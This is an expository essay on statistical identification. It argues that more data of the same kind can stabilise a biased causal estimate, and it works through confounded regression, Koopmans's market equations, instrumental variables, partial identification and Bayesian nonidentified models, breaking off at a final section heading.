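# Causal and sample-dependent parts of a learned model: what would show that more data leaves the causal part unchanged

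## The proposal and the distinctions it rests on

A learned model is a set of numerical settings that a computer has fitted to data and uses to predict or decide. It can be as small as a regression line through a scatter of points or as large as a deep neural network with billions of settings. Models of either size can pick up different sorts of regularities. If tutoring helps pupils, a model fitted to school records may reflect that effect. It may also reflect things peculiar to those records, such as which families paid for tutors that year, or chance. The difference hardly matters for forecasting next year's marks in the same schools, but it matters a great deal to a ministry considering paying for tutors, because it needs to know what effect tutoring has.

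One proposal is to trust a learned model if its builders identify which parts represent causes and which only reflect the sample, and show that more data leaves the causal parts unchanged. The other parts may change as the sample grows without counting against the model.

Two published works contain ideas similar to the proposal. Mouchart, Orsi and Wunsch (2020), in *Causality in Econometric Modeling*, say a major aim of their method is to separate "structural from incidental components" of a data-generating process, which is the mechanism in the world that produces the observations, including causes nobody recorded. McCormick (2026), in *Position*, wants anyone who claims to have discovered a mechanism to attach a "mechanism card". This short appendix states what they assume stays fixed under intervention, how their measurements relate to the things they care about, which questions those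 assumptions answer and which remain open. It must also include at least one possible finding that would rule the mechanism out. The card covers the labelling half of the proposal rather well, but McCormick would disagree with the other half, arguing that a larger sample of the same kind can improve a model's predictions without helping to identify the mechanism.

### One case and its vocabulary

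Suppose a school recorded each pupil's hours of private tutoring and final exam mark, and the pupils with more tutoring did better. Parents who push their children harder hire tutors for more hours and also supervise homework, which would raise marks even without a tutor. The school recorded nothing about parents, so parental pressure is a latent variable, a quantity that helps produce the data but that nobody observed. It is also a confounder, a common cause of two variables that makes their association differ from the effect of one on the other.

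*The Identification of Structural Characteristics* (Koopmans and Reiersol, 1950) contains much of the remaining vocabulary. A structure is one fully specified candidate for the data-generating process, including its equations, the numbers in them, and the distribution of the latent variables. In one structure for the school, tutoring might add three marks an hour and parents nothing, while in another, tutoring might add one mark and parents the rest. A model in econometrics is the set of structures that the investigator's assumptions allow, whereas a learned model is a single fitted object. Each structure produces exactly one distribution of the observed variables, but different structures often produce the same distribution. Such structures are observationally equivalent, and no amount of data on those variables can distinguish them.

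*Gears vs Behavior*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives a simple example of this. Turning a crank on one side of a closed box turns a wheel on the other. Hundreds of thousands of readings of the crank and wheel are enough to make very accurate predictions, but a box with three gears can give the same readings as a box with five.

Estimation is therefore separate from identification. Estimation means approximating, from a finite sample, a quantity that the distribution of the data determines. A quantity is identified if only one value of it is consistent with the assumptions and the exact distribution of the observed variables. Koopmans and Reiersol note that a very large sample brings the investigator close to exact knowledge of the distribution, but they add, "Anything not implied in this distribution is not a possible object of statistical inference." Franklin M. Fisher gives an example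 in *Statistical Identifiability*. If the mean of a measurement equals one unknown minus another, an investigator can estimate the difference to any desired precision without ever learning either unknown.

An intervention sets a variable from outside and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged. If the school assigns tutoring hours by lottery, the lottery replaces the parents' choice of hours but doesn't change how an hour of tutoring affects a mark. Causal parts are expected to stay the same because of this assumption, which *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020) states as a principle of independent causal mechanisms, under which intervening on one mechanism changes none of the others. Accordingly, in *Inferring Causal Relations by Modelling Structures*, Mouchart, Russo and Wunsch (2010) require a structural model to be stable under a large class of interventions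 or changes of environment. They do not think stability is enough, and also want the model's parts to make sense as mechanisms given existing knowledge in the field. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright has proved theorems on which invariance is a mark of causality, but they hold for particular definitions of invariance, intervention and causal claim.

The changes in all of these accounts are changes in the world, and a longer file from the same school isn't one.

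### A slope that settles on the wrong number

Collecting more data does not change the effect of an hour of tutoring in a given population, but the estimate of that effect moves a little whenever new pupils join the sample. The most one can reasonably require of an "unchanged" estimate is that it move no more than sampling error allows. For ordinary estimators, the standard error, roughly the typical distance between the estimate and the value it converges to, is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so four times as many pupils halve it.

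Now put numbers on the school. Let Z, U, E and W be independent standard normal variables (bell-shaped, with mean 0 and variance 1), and let

X = Z + U + E

Y = X + U + W

X is tutoring and Y is the exam mark, both measured as deviations from their averages. U is parental pressure, which the school did not observe. Z is something that affects marks only through tutoring, such as the size of a voucher that the town hands out at random. E and W stand for everything else. If someone intervenes to raise X by one unit, Y rises by exactly 1, which is the true effect.

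Regressing Y on X gives a different value. With unlimited data, the slope equals the covariance of X and Y divided by the variance of X. The covariance is 4, of which 3 comes from X itself and 1 from U, which enters both equations. The variance of X is 3, so the slope converges to 4/3, or about 1.333. Y has variance 7, of which the regression line accounts for 16/3, leaving a residual variance of 5/3. The standard error of the slope is therefore √((5/3)/(3n)), or about 0.745/√n.

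| Observations | Standard error | 95% range, centred on 1.333 | Distance from 1.333 to the true effect, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.075 | 1.19 to 1.48 | 4.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.0075 | 1.319 to 1.348 | 45 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00075 | 1.3319 to 1.3348 | 447 |

This slope would pass the proposal's test. Estimates from the first hundred pupils and from a million would typically differ by about 0.07, as sampling error predicts, and further data would barely change the slope. But it converges to a value a third larger than the true one, and more data makes the usual interval exclude the true value more firmly.

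The same point holds in other set-ups. *Bias remaining after adjusting for pre treatment variables* (2024), a post on a statistics blog, simulates a yes-or-no treatment whose true effect is 0.5. The code draws 1,000 samples of 100 units each and leaves out a background variable that makes treatment more likely and also raises the outcome. The average estimate is 0.599. Titiunik (2015) points out more generally that adding observations does not remove this kind of bias from a mis-specified regression. McCormick gives the historical example of the theory that foul air causes epidemics. Smells and stagnant water did predict disease, and more cases of the same kind might not have provided evidence against the theory.

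The slope does not identify the effect of X on Y. An investigator who sees only X and Y cannot split 1.333 into an effect of 1 and a bias of 0.333, much as in Fisher's example of the two unknowns. A structure with no confounder, in which each unit of X raises Y by 1.333 and independent noise accounts for the remaining variation in Y, produces the same joint distribution. Structures in which the effect is zero or negative also produce it when a suitably strong confounder makes up the difference.

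Stability under more data also can't distinguish the causal parts of a learned model from the rest, because more data from one process makes ordinary estimates converge whether or not they are causal. The average amount of tutoring converges, for example. The slope of the backwards regression, which predicts tutoring from marks, converges to 4/7, even though marks in a June exam don't cause tutoring in March.

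More data can help expose overfitting, in which a model fits noise peculiar to one sample. In their 2020 paper, Mouchart and colleagues describe how this happens when researchers run many regressions to choose their control variables. A larger sample is a reasonable remedy. In *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, Steinhardt distinguishes overfitting from the error caused by wrong assumptions, which can persist however much data there is. For example, suppose a straight line is fitted to the curve y = x². The best slope is 1 if the values of x are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and 3 if they are spread evenly between 1 and 2. In either case the estimated slope will stabilize as observations are added, but the line still won't describe the curve.

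### Three things that "more data" can mean

"More data" can mean more observations from the same process, observations from changed conditions, or newly measured variables. Many people who appeal to more data mean the second or third, and the proposal is stronger in those cases.

Changed conditions can expose the bias in the tutoring slope because the bias depends on how tutoring comes about. In general the slope converges to

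1 + var(U) / (var(Z) + var(U) + var(E)).

In a second town where the vouchers vary more, with var(Z) = 4, the slope is 1 + 1/6, or 1.167. An investigator who compares the towns sees that the slope has changed and has grounds to reject it as causal, although the effect is 1 in both places. If the second town instead differs only in the variance of W, which is how erratic its exam marking is, the slope is 1.333 in both towns and the comparison doesn't reveal the bias. Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, warn of the same problem in machine learning, where methods that search for stable relations may converge to "spurious but stable correlations" when all the training environments share the same confounding. A reader commenting on Steinhardt's post gives the example of siblings' eye colours, which are reliably correlated though neither causes the other.

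McCormick's simulation of Mendel's peas shows that the right change of conditions can separate two accounts that more data can't. When hybrid plants that are round and yellow breed among themselves, their offspring fall into four visible classes in the ratio 9:3:3:1. Mendel's rules of inheritance give that ratio, but so does a pair of weighted coin flips with no inheritance involved, one for shape and one for colour, each landing on the dominant trait three times in four. Neither six thousand nor six million offspring from this cross could separate the two accounts. If the hybrids are crossed with wrinkled green plants instead, Mendel's rules give four equal classes, while the coin flips still give 9:3:3:1.

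McCormick also trained 60 small neural networks on the original cross alone and 60 on several labelled crosses, then measured how much the networks in each group disagreed about that second cross. Among the best-fitting networks, the average spread of the predicted probabilities was 0.095 in the first group and 0.029 in the second. Some of that difference arises simply because the second group had seen such crosses in training, and networks that agree can still all be wrong.

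If the school surveys the parents and so records U, the coefficient on X in a regression of Y on both X and U converges to the true value of 1, with a standard error of about 0.71 divided by the square root of n. With U recorded for 100 pupils, the estimate is typically within about 0.07 of the true value, whereas without U it is still off by 0.333 even with a million pupils. *Impact of omitted variables on estimating causal effects* (2017) reports a similar result from a simulation in which a regression on 500 observations with all 100 relevant variables estimated a treatment effect better than any of the methods tried on 100,000 observations with only 90 of those variables.

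Adding a new variable can, however, make the estimate worse. If the school records Z and adds it as an ordinary control, the slope on X converges to 1.5, because holding Z fixed removes variation in tutoring that had nothing to do with parents. Yet Z is an instrument, meaning that it shifts the supposed cause, is unrelated to the confounder, and affects the outcome only through that cause. Econometricians can therefore use it to recover the true effect with a different method, instrumental-variable estimation. The value of even a well-chosen measurement depends on the assumptions about where it belongs in the equations.

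A laboratory that enlarges a network's training set may well add more text from the old sources, text from new ones, and perhaps a new kind of input such as images, all at once and without recording the proportions. McCormick grants that scale helps when it brings in new environments or measurements, and asks researchers to state explicitly what they added and test what it achieves. Without such a record, if part of the network stays the same after the enlargement, researchers can't tell whether it passed a demanding test or an uninformative one.

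Better evidence would have to bear on the assumptions that separate 1 from 1.333. A proof of identification can show that only one value of the effect fits the distribution under stated assumptions, and statistical tests can sometimes show that one of those assumptions is false. Investigators can check whether a relation changes when something else does, either over time or across environments. They can run a randomised experiment, which removes the link between tutoring and parents, and compare its result with the estimate. With deep networks, they can also retrain on different data and measure which internal parts turn out the same.

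## Proofs from exclusion restrictions in econometrics

Econometricians worked out in the 1940s how to prove that a quantity is identified. *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction* (Koopmans, 1949) explains the method through examples, most of them about a single market. Markets are a hard case because buyers respond to the price and also help to set it.

### Demand, supply and a prankster

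A demand equation gives the quantity buyers would take at each price, and a supply equation gives the quantity sellers would offer. The market settles where the two quantities are equal, and an investigator sees only that one price and quantity in each period. Koopmans uses letters for the slopes, but numbers make the trouble easier to see. Let p and q be price and quantity, measured as deviations from their averages, and suppose the truth is

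Demand: q = −p + u

Supply: q = p + v

where u and v are latent variables with mean zero, such as changes in buyers' tastes and in sellers' costs. Solving the equations gives p = (u − v)/2 and q = (u + v)/2. If u and v are independent and equally variable, price and quantity are uncorrelated, and the slope from regressing quantity on price converges to 0. That is the slope of neither equation.

A cleverer method wouldn't help. Koopmans shows why by imagining a prankster who knows the true equations. The prankster adds two-thirds of the demand equation to one-third of the supply equation and announces the result as demand. He then adds two-fifths of the demand equation to three-fifths of the supply equation and calls that supply. With the numbers above he gets

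False demand: q = −p/3 + (2u + v)/3

False supply: q = p/5 + (2u + 3v)/5

Every price and quantity that satisfies the true equations also satisfies these. The false equations have the same form as the true ones, and their slopes have the signs an economist would expect, so no number of observations can expose the fraud. (An investigator who knew that u and v were independent could expose it, because the two false error terms are correlated, but the model doesn't include that assumption.)

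The difference between the true and false equations matters when someone wants to change the market. If the government puts a tax of 1 on each unit sold, the quantity falls by 1/2 under the true equations but by only 1/8 under the false ones. *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics* (Heckman, 1999) credits Jacob Marschak with using the example of an untried tax to show why economists need the separate equations.

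The true slopes in this example are constant by assumption. *Model Identification and Non-unique Structure* makes the general point that structure, understood as what stays invariant when information is extended, need not be identifiable. So a causal part can stay the same as data accumulate even if nobody can work out its value.

### Adding rainfall and income

Koopmans next lets rainfall affect supply. He suggests thinking of wild fruit, since pickers can respond to today's price, whereas for most crops the response comes later. With r for rainfall, the equations become

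Demand: q = −p + u

Supply: q = p + r + v

We assume that the new variable, rainfall, is independent of u and v and that it does not enter the demand equation. The second is called an exclusion restriction, the assumption that a given variable has no direct effect on a given outcome.

Adding two-thirds of the demand equation to one-third of the supply equation gives q = −p/3 + r/3 + (2u + v)/3. This can't be the demand equation, because it contains rainfall, which the model excludes from demand. Moving rainfall into the error term doesn't help, because the error would then be correlated with rainfall, which the model also rules out. Only the true demand equation satisfies both restrictions. A false supply equation can still satisfy the model's restrictions, since rainfall is allowed there. For example, one and a half times the supply equation minus half the demand equation gives a supply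 slope of 2, when the true slope is 1.

Rain changes the quantity that sellers offer but not buyers' behaviour, so the resulting prices and quantities trace out the demand curve. One more unit of rain raises the quantity by 1/2 and lowers the price by 1/2. The ratio of those changes is −1, which is the slope of demand.

If rain has no effect on supply, both changes are zero and the ratio is undefined. Rainfall data then carry no information about either slope. Koopmans notes that investigators can test for this failure because it depends only on the distribution of the observed variables, and that the test becomes more conclusive as the sample grows. More data helps to settle whether rain affects the market at all, but not whether it affects buyers directly.

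Finally, let consumers' income, i, enter demand, so that q = −p + i + u. Each equation now leaves out something that appears in the other, so no mixture of the two has the same form as either one. Each unit of income raises both price and quantity by 1/2, which gives the supply slope of 1. Koopmans says he assumes that income is independent of the error terms to keep the example small, not because he believes it. He grants that the price and quantity in any market affect income to some extent, and that disturbances in one market may go along with disturbances in others.

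### Counting the exclusions

Showing that no mixture works isn't enough on its own to prove that an equation is identified, because there might be some other way to build an equivalent structure. Koopmans proves that there is no other way in a linear system if error terms from different periods are independent and no outside variable is an exact linear function of the others. Every equivalent structure in the model then comes from replacing each equation with a linear combination of the equations, so ruling out the mixtures is enough to show that the equation is identified.

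The theorem leads to two conditions for identifying an equation in a system of G equations. The order condition requires the equation to leave out at least G − 1 of the system's variables, which is necessary but not sufficient. The rank condition concerns the coefficients that the left-out variables have in the other G − 1 equations. When these coefficients are arranged in a matrix with one row for each equation, at least one square block with G − 1 rows and columns must have a non-zero determinant. This condition is necessary and sufficient when exclusions are the only restrictions.

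A market has two equations, so G − 1 = 1 and each equation must leave out at least one variable. The block is a single number, the coefficient of that variable in the other equation.

| Variables besides price and quantity | Left out of demand | Left out of supply | What is identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Nothing | Neither equation |
| Rainfall in supply | Rainfall | Nothing | Demand, if rainfall affects supply |
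| Rainfall in supply, income in demand | Rainfall | Income | Demand, if rainfall affects supply; supply, if income affects demand |
| This year's and last year's income in demand | Nothing | Both incomes | Supply, if either income affects demand; within demand, only the ratio of the two income effects |

The last row comes from another of Koopmans's examples. Mixing some of the supply equation into the demand equation changes the price slope but multiplies both income coefficients by the same number, so their ratio stays the same. An investigator could learn how much last year's income matters relative to this year's without learning how buyers respond to price.

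Assumptions about the error terms can also identify an equation. If the model with rainfall also assumes that u and v are independent, supply is identified too, because any false supply equation would have an error term correlated with u.

Larger systems need more exclusions. Koopmans takes a three-equation model in which savings equal investment and each depends on this year's and last year's income. The savings and investment equations each leave out one variable but need to leave out two, so neither is identified. The economist Mordecai Ezekiel had tried to solve this by splitting investment into four categories, such as housing or plant and equipment. In Koopmans's six-equation version of Ezekiel's model, every behavioural equation passes both conditions. Splitting investment would not have helped if all four categories had depended on the same two incomes. The equations pass because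 some variables, such as a cycle peculiar to housing, appear in one equation and are excluded from the others, and there must be good reasons for each exclusion.

### How the choice of model affects the answer

Koopmans and Reiersol's definitions don't depend on markets or linear relationships. A structure S generates a distribution H(y | S) of the observed variables y, and two structures S and S* are equivalent if H(y | S) = H(y | S*) for all y. A model identifies a parameter in S if that parameter has the same value in every structure in the model that is equivalent to S.

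Identification is defined only over structures that belong to the model, so an analyst can obtain it by shrinking the model. In the school example, X is tutoring, Y is the exam mark and the true effect is 1. If the analyst admits only structures in which nothing affects both tutoring and marks, every admitted structure that fits the distribution of X and Y has an effect of 4/3. This validly proves that the effect is identified within that model, but the value is wrong.

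Koopmans and Reiersol warned researchers against the temptation to choose a model because it identifies the quantity they want. They thought honesty required researchers to base that choice only on prior knowledge of the subject and possibly the model's simplicity.

### The voucher as an instrument

The school's voucher is an instrument, like rainfall, and the analyst assumes it does not appear in the equation for marks. Heckman traces the use of such instruments to Philip Wright in 1928 and, independently, to Olav Reiersol in 1945. Philip's son, the geneticist Sewall Wright, may have been the real inventor.

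Biørn (2017), in *Identification, Instruments, Omitted Variables, and Rudimentary Models*, derives the formula in a few lines. Write Y = βX + e, where β is the effect and e is everything else that affects marks. Taking the covariance of both sides with the voucher Z gives

cov(Z, Y) = β cov(Z, X) + cov(Z, e).

If Z is uncorrelated with e and correlated with X, then β = cov(Z, Y)/cov(Z, X). Hausman and Taylor (1983) showed that for systems like those of Koopmans, identifiability is equivalent to having enough instruments.

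In the running example, where X = Z + U + E and Y = X + U + W, the covariances of X and Y with Z are both 1, so their ratio converges to the true effect of 1. Parental pressure, U, still affects the marks and is still unrecorded, but it drops out of both covariances because it is unrelated to the voucher. The standard error is about 1.41/√n, nearly twice that of the ordinary regression, because the method uses only the variation in tutoring that comes from vouchers.

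Now suppose that families who receive a voucher spend the money they save on textbooks, and that this raises marks directly:

Y = X + 0.2Z + U + W

The covariance of Z and Y becomes 1.2, and the ratio converges to 1.2. Its standard error is about 1.30/√n, no larger than before. With 10,000 pupils, the estimate would usually fall between 0.97 and 1.03 if the voucher had no direct effect, and between 1.17 and 1.23 if it had this direct effect. Drawing the vouchers by lottery wouldn't prevent the error, because a lottery makes Z unrelated to parental pressure but doesn't affect what families do with the savings.

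The analyst can't detect the problem from the residuals either, because subtracting 1.2X from Y leaves 0.8U − 0.2E + W, which doesn't contain Z. Any effect of tutoring fits the observed distribution equally well, as long as it and the voucher's direct effect add up to 1.2. Tutoring could add 1 and the voucher 0.2, or tutoring could add nothing and the voucher 1.2. The analyst gets a single answer only by assuming that the direct effect is zero.

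Heckman states the general rule that "just-identifying assumptions are untestable". These are assumptions just strong enough to determine a single value for a causal quantity. Different sets of such assumptions can give different causal accounts of the same data. An investigator with more exclusion restrictions than necessary can test some of them, but only by assuming others hold.

An instrument can still be useful when its exclusion restriction is false. With a direct effect of 0.2, the ordinary regression converges to 1.4, so the instrumental-variable estimate is still closer to the true value. It becomes worse than the regression estimate when the direct effect exceeds 0.5. If the voucher changed tutoring less, the same direct effect would cause a larger error.

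The formula also assumes that an hour of tutoring helps every pupil equally. Heckman and Pinto (2022), in *Causality and Econometrics*, explain what happens without that assumption when both the voucher and tutoring are yes-or-no. Some pupils would take tutoring with or without a voucher, some would never take it, some would take it only with a voucher, and a few might take it only without one. If the last group is empty, the corresponding ratio gives the average effect for pupils who take tutoring only with a voucher. A different voucher scheme might persuade different families and so give a different number, and both numbers would be correct for the pupils they describe.

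### The attack on the restrictions

The Cowles Commission hoped to use these methods on whole economies. According to Leamer (1985), it clearly held that researchers could draw causal conclusions without experiments, and it had a definite programme for doing so. The programme depended on having enough believable exclusion restrictions.

Liu (1960), in *Underidentification, Structural Estimation, and Forecasting*, denied that economists had valid exclusion restrictions. Nearly all the models of the time left out more variables than identification needed, supposedly because economic theory justified it. Liu argued that theory in fact required many more variables in each equation, which would probably leave the equations unidentified. If the published estimates looked reasonable, that was probably because the errors from the various omissions had cancelled out. For forecasting, he recommended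 regressing the variables of interest on the predetermined ones, without trying to recover the separate behavioural equations.

Sims (1980), in *Macroeconomics and Reality*, credited Liu and called the identification of the large models "incredible", partly because economists wrote the equations one at a time. An economist studying only the demand for meat might sensibly include a variable for Easter, when many families buy ham, and leave out the prices of most other goods. But the same households decide how much to spend on meat and shoes, how much to work and how much to save, so in principle a variable that affects one of these decisions belongs in the equations for all of them. Shortcuts that are harmless in a study of one market can therefore form a bad set of restrictions when economists combine dozens of them in a model of the whole economy.

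Modelers had also treated many variables as exogenous by default. One large model of the American economy treated more than 90 variables as strictly exogenous, meaning unrelated to the error terms, while most of its equations contained no more than six or eight variables, so on paper it easily had enough exclusions. But Sims observed that its builders had treated some variables, such as the volume of exports, as exogenous because explaining them would have taken too much work. Others, such as the Federal Reserve's discount rate, were treated as exogenous because they were policy variables, although policymakers plainly respond to the economy.

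His best-known example concerns expectations. American coffee drinkers' tastes don't depend on the temperature in Brazil, so Brazilian weather looks like an ideal variable to exclude from American demand. Yet Americans who read about a frost might stockpile coffee before the price goes up. The market from earlier shows how much this could matter. Let r now stand for good weather in Brazil, which raises supply by 1 per unit, and suppose that it also lowers demand by 0.5 because buyers stop worrying about a shortage:

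Demand: q = −p − 0.5r + u

Supply: q = p + r + v

If an analyst wrongly excludes weather from the demand equation and uses it as an instrument, the estimated slope converges to −1/3 instead of the true −1. This mistake alone produces the prankster's false demand equation.

Sims accepted some exclusion restrictions. He agreed that weather affects the supply of grain and "not (much)" the demand for it, and called this a powerful source of identifying restrictions. He objected that the large models had few such restrictions compared with their numbers of equations and variables. Christiano (2012), in *Christopher A. Sims and Vector Autoregressions*, makes his objection sound broader, as though he found it incredible that any variable could affect only one side of a market. The size of the direct effect on demand matters. If good weather lowered coffee demand by 0.05 instead of 0.5, the estimated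 slope would be about −0.90, which many people would find close enough.

Sims proposed predicting each variable from the past values of all of them, in a system called a vector autoregression. This needs no exclusion restrictions and works well for forecasting, but finding the effect of a particular shock still requires assumptions about causes. Christiano explains that a system of N variables has N² unknown numbers linking its prediction errors to the underlying economic shocks, while the variances and covariances of those errors supply only N(N + 1)/2 equations. With six variables, as in Sims's example, there are 36 unknowns and 21 equations, so the assumptions have to supply at least some of the missing equations.

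### The defence from theory and institutions

Defenders of exclusion restrictions look for them outside the dataset. Koopmans wanted them to come from "theory", which for him included not only abstract economics but also technological knowledge, what people reveal about their motives in interviews, and legal and institutional rules such as tax schedules and price controls. Some of the resulting restrictions are much firmer than others. An analyst can look up whether a tax applied to a certain group of firms, but the claim that a variable has no influence on households' savings may rest on little more than intuition.

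Heckman accepts that all causal knowledge of this kind is conditional on assumptions, and regards the discovery of this as one of the main achievements of twentieth-century econometrics. He concedes to critics that economic data had not yielded many stable structural parameters and that many economists did not believe the published estimates. He still defends structural estimation because forecasting a new policy's effects requires some account of how people will respond to it. Forecasts made without explicit structure still need assumptions, which are then harder to see.

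Against researchers who prefer simpler methods modelled on experiments, Heckman and Pinto argue that writing out the equations, including the unobserved causes, lets other people judge whether an assumption makes sense as a description of behaviour. Biørn similarly quotes the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who asks why researchers who distrust structural models are comfortable with instruments, when choosing an instrument also means assuming an exclusion. On the other side, Biørn quotes Angrist and Krueger, who say that they choose each instrument because of a well-developed story about how it works, and that some elaborate models rest on exclusions that nobody has examined.

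The two sides disagree more about how many good exclusions exist than about logic. The critics seem right about models that needed dozens of them at once. The defenders have the better case for a single market, or a single voucher scheme with known rules, because there are only a few possible direct effects and researchers can investigate them.

Heckman and Pinto call identification a "purely mental activity", which analysts carry out on a hypothetical population. If the voucher is unrelated to parental pressure and affects marks only through tutoring, the ratio is guaranteed to converge to the true effect. But an analyst can make the same assumptions and give the same proof when the assumptions are false and the ratio converges to 1.2. To find out whether they are false, the school would do better to ask the families what they did with the money they saved than to add another million pupils.

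## Proofs about what more data cannot settle

If the school can't find out what families did with the money they saved, it has no good reason to assume that the voucher's direct effect on marks is exactly zero. As in the textbook example, the data then identify only the sum β + γ, where β is the effect of an hour of tutoring and γ is the direct effect of one unit of voucher. The instrumental-variable ratio converges to this sum, which is 1.2 if the true values are β = 1 and γ = 0.2.

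### Bounds on the effect

The school may still be able to put bounds on γ. Textbooks are unlikely to lower marks, and teachers might judge that no realistic amount of textbook buying could add more than 0.3. If γ lies between 0 and 0.3, then β = 1.2 − γ lies between 0.9 and 1.2. In a small sample, both ends of this range are uncertain because the school has only an estimate of the sum. Data from more pupils removes that uncertainty, but the range stays 0.3 wide.

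Econometricians use the term partial identification when the assumptions and the data confine a quantity to a range rather than a single value, however much data there is. Charles Manski did much to develop the approach from 1989 onwards. A range is sometimes enough to make a decision. If tutoring is worth its cost whenever an hour adds at least 0.8 marks, the ministry can go ahead without knowing the exact effect. If the break-even point is 1.1 marks, the ministry can't decide from these bounds, and data on another million pupils wouldn't change that.

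The width of the range depends on how much the analyst assumes. With the same data, the school could report 1.2 by assuming that γ is zero, 0.9 to 1.2 by assuming the teachers' limits, or no bounds by assuming nothing about γ. Manski calls this trade-off the Law of Decreasing Credibility, because the conclusions become less believable as the analyst assumes more. *The lure of incredible certitude* (Manski, 2020) criticises economists and other researchers for commonly reporting single numbers with more certainty than they can justify. The voucher study could easily become an example, because with a million pupils its standard error is 0.0013, while the error from the false exclusion restriction is 0.2.

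The teachers' limits are an assumption too. If γ were 0.5, the ratio would converge to 1.5, and the school would report a range of 1.2 to 1.5, which excludes the true effect of 1. The teachers' limits are a weaker assumption than γ = 0 and so more likely to be true, but the school can't check either assumption with these data.

Conley, Hansen and Rossi (2012), in *Plausibly Exogenous*, give practical methods for instruments whose exclusion restriction is doubtful. In the simplest, the analyst picks a possible value of γ, the direct effect of the instrument Z on the outcome, subtracts γZ from the outcome and computes the usual instrumental-variable confidence interval. The analyst repeats this for every value of γ considered possible and reports the union of the intervals. Conley and colleagues applied their methods to the effect of 401(k) retirement accounts on savings, the response of margarine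 sales to price, and the return to schooling. For retirement accounts, the usual instrument is whether an employer offers a plan, and one worry is that such employers attract people who would save more anyway. In two of the three cases, Conley and colleagues could relax the exclusion restriction substantially and still get informative results.

A weaker instrument leaves a wider range of possible values for β. If a unit of voucher raised tutoring by only half an hour, the ratio would converge to β + 2γ, and the same limits on γ would leave a range 0.6 wide.

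### Beliefs that never update

A Bayesian analyst starts with a probability distribution over the unknowns, called the prior, and updates it with the data to get a posterior. The school can replace the exclusion restriction with a prior for γ and still obtain a posterior for β, which seems to avoid the problem. The statistician Dennis Lindley remarked in 1971 that unidentifiability "causes no real difficulty in the Bayesian approach". San Martín and González (2010), in *Bayesian identifiability*, quote the remark as an example of the controversy over the subject.

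According to *How likelihood and identification went Bayesian*, statisticians at first disagreed about whether identification concerned the prior, the likelihood or the posterior. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data under a model for each value of the unknowns. Joseph Kadane answered in the mid-1970s that identification is a property of the likelihood, so it is the same for Bayesians as for anyone else. Dreze (1974), in *Bayesian theory of identification in simultaneous equations models*, studied the question for systems like Koopmans's market.

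Kadane's point has a short proof behind it. Let φ stand for everything the data can identify, and let λ be a quantity that makes no difference to the distribution of the data once φ is fixed. By Bayes' rule,

p(λ | φ, data) = p(data | φ, λ) p(λ | φ) / p(data | φ).

Once φ is fixed, λ does not affect the probability of the data, so p(data | φ, λ) equals p(data | φ). The two cancel in Bayes' rule, leaving the prior p(λ | φ). Gustafson (2020) notes in *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* that this holds for any dataset, and Florens and Simoni (2021) set out a more general version in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*.

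In the school example φ includes the sum β + γ, and λ can be γ. Suppose β has a flat prior, which favours no value over any other, and γ has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. Because the prior for β is flat, learning the sum gives no reason to revise beliefs about γ. The posterior for β then has a mean close to 1.2 and a variance of about 0.01 + 1.68/n. As n grows, the sampling variance of the ratio, 1.68/n, disappears and leaves the prior variance of γ, 0.01. With unlimited data, the posterior for β has mean 1.2 and standard deviation 0.1.

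| Pupils | 95% range if γ is assumed to be 0 | Range if γ is between 0 and 0.3 | 95% range with the normal prior for γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.946 to 1.454 | 0.646 to 1.454 | 0.879 to 1.521 |
| 10,000 | 1.175 to 1.225 | 0.875 to 1.225 | 1.002 to 1.398 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.197 to 1.203 | 0.897 to 1.203 | 1.004 to 1.396 |
| Unlimited | 1.2 exactly | 0.9 to 1.2 | 1.004 to 1.396 |

The ranges in the table assume that the estimated ratio is exactly 1.2. With 100 pupils, all three ranges contain the true effect of 1. With 10,000 pupils, the range based on the normal prior just excludes it, because the true direct effect of 0.2 is two standard deviations from what the analyst expected. An analyst who had centred the prior on 0.15 would get a posterior centred on 1.05, and no further data from this school could show which analyst had the better prior.

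Beliefs about an unidentified quantity can change, however. Suppose the analyst had expected β to be about 1, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and kept the same prior for γ. The expected sum was 1, but the data show that it is 1.2. The analyst attributes most of the extra 0.2 to β because its prior was less certain. With unlimited data, the posterior mean of β is 1.16 and that of γ is 0.04, and the standard deviation for γ falls from 0.1 to about 0.09. The belief about γ changes only because the priors determine how to divide the surprise in the sum. *On Identification of Bayesian DSGE Models*, which deals with models of whole economies, warns that a posterior can differ from its prior even when the parameter is unidentified and the priors are independent.

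Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, says there is "no Bayesian free lunch" in such an analysis, because the prior and posterior are identical for some quantities. One such quantity in the example just given is β − 4γ, which has mean 1 and variance 0.2 both before the school collects any data and after it collects unlimited data. Poirier also warns about priors that are not proper probability distributions. If the analyst gave both β and γ flat priors, β would have no proper posterior, since every division of 1.2 would remain equally likely.

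Florens and Simoni find a partial exception. In some models with very flexible distributions, a prior can identify a parameter that the likelihood alone does not. The prior does this by linking that parameter to one that the data determine, so the analyst still has to defend the link.

### Thirty-six missing tests

Gustafson shows the same thing with an HIV survey of 787 people, in which 699 results were negative, 52 were positive and 36 were missing. If all the missing results would have been negative, 6.6% of the sample had HIV, and if all would have been positive, 11.2% did. Assuming that infection was unrelated to whether a result was missing gives an estimate of 6.9%.

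Without that assumption, Gustafson gives every possible share of positives among the missing results the same prior probability. The posterior for that share stays flat whatever the survey finds, so the posterior for HIV prevalence never shrinks to a point. A larger survey with the same proportions would determine the lowest and highest possible prevalence more exactly, but the gap between them would remain.

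Gustafson then considers an investigator who gives the assumption a prior probability of one half. After the survey this probability rises to 0.789, even though nobody can test the assumption with these data. The probability rises because the two priors differed in how many results they implied would be missing. Under the prior used with the assumption, any missing fraction was equally likely, while the prior used without it gave more weight to fractions near one half. Few results were missing, which was more probable under the first prior, but the number of missing results carries no information about whether infected people were likelier to be among them.

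An unlimited sample with the same proportions would raise the probability only to about 0.79. Whatever the missing fraction, the limit would be at least 0.4, so the investigator could never reject the assumption outright. Hedging in this way can still be useful. In Gustafson's calculations, it reduced the typical error by 16% across situations where the assumption was true half the time, and increased it by 12% where the assumption was never true.

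### When a part stays the same because no data bear on it

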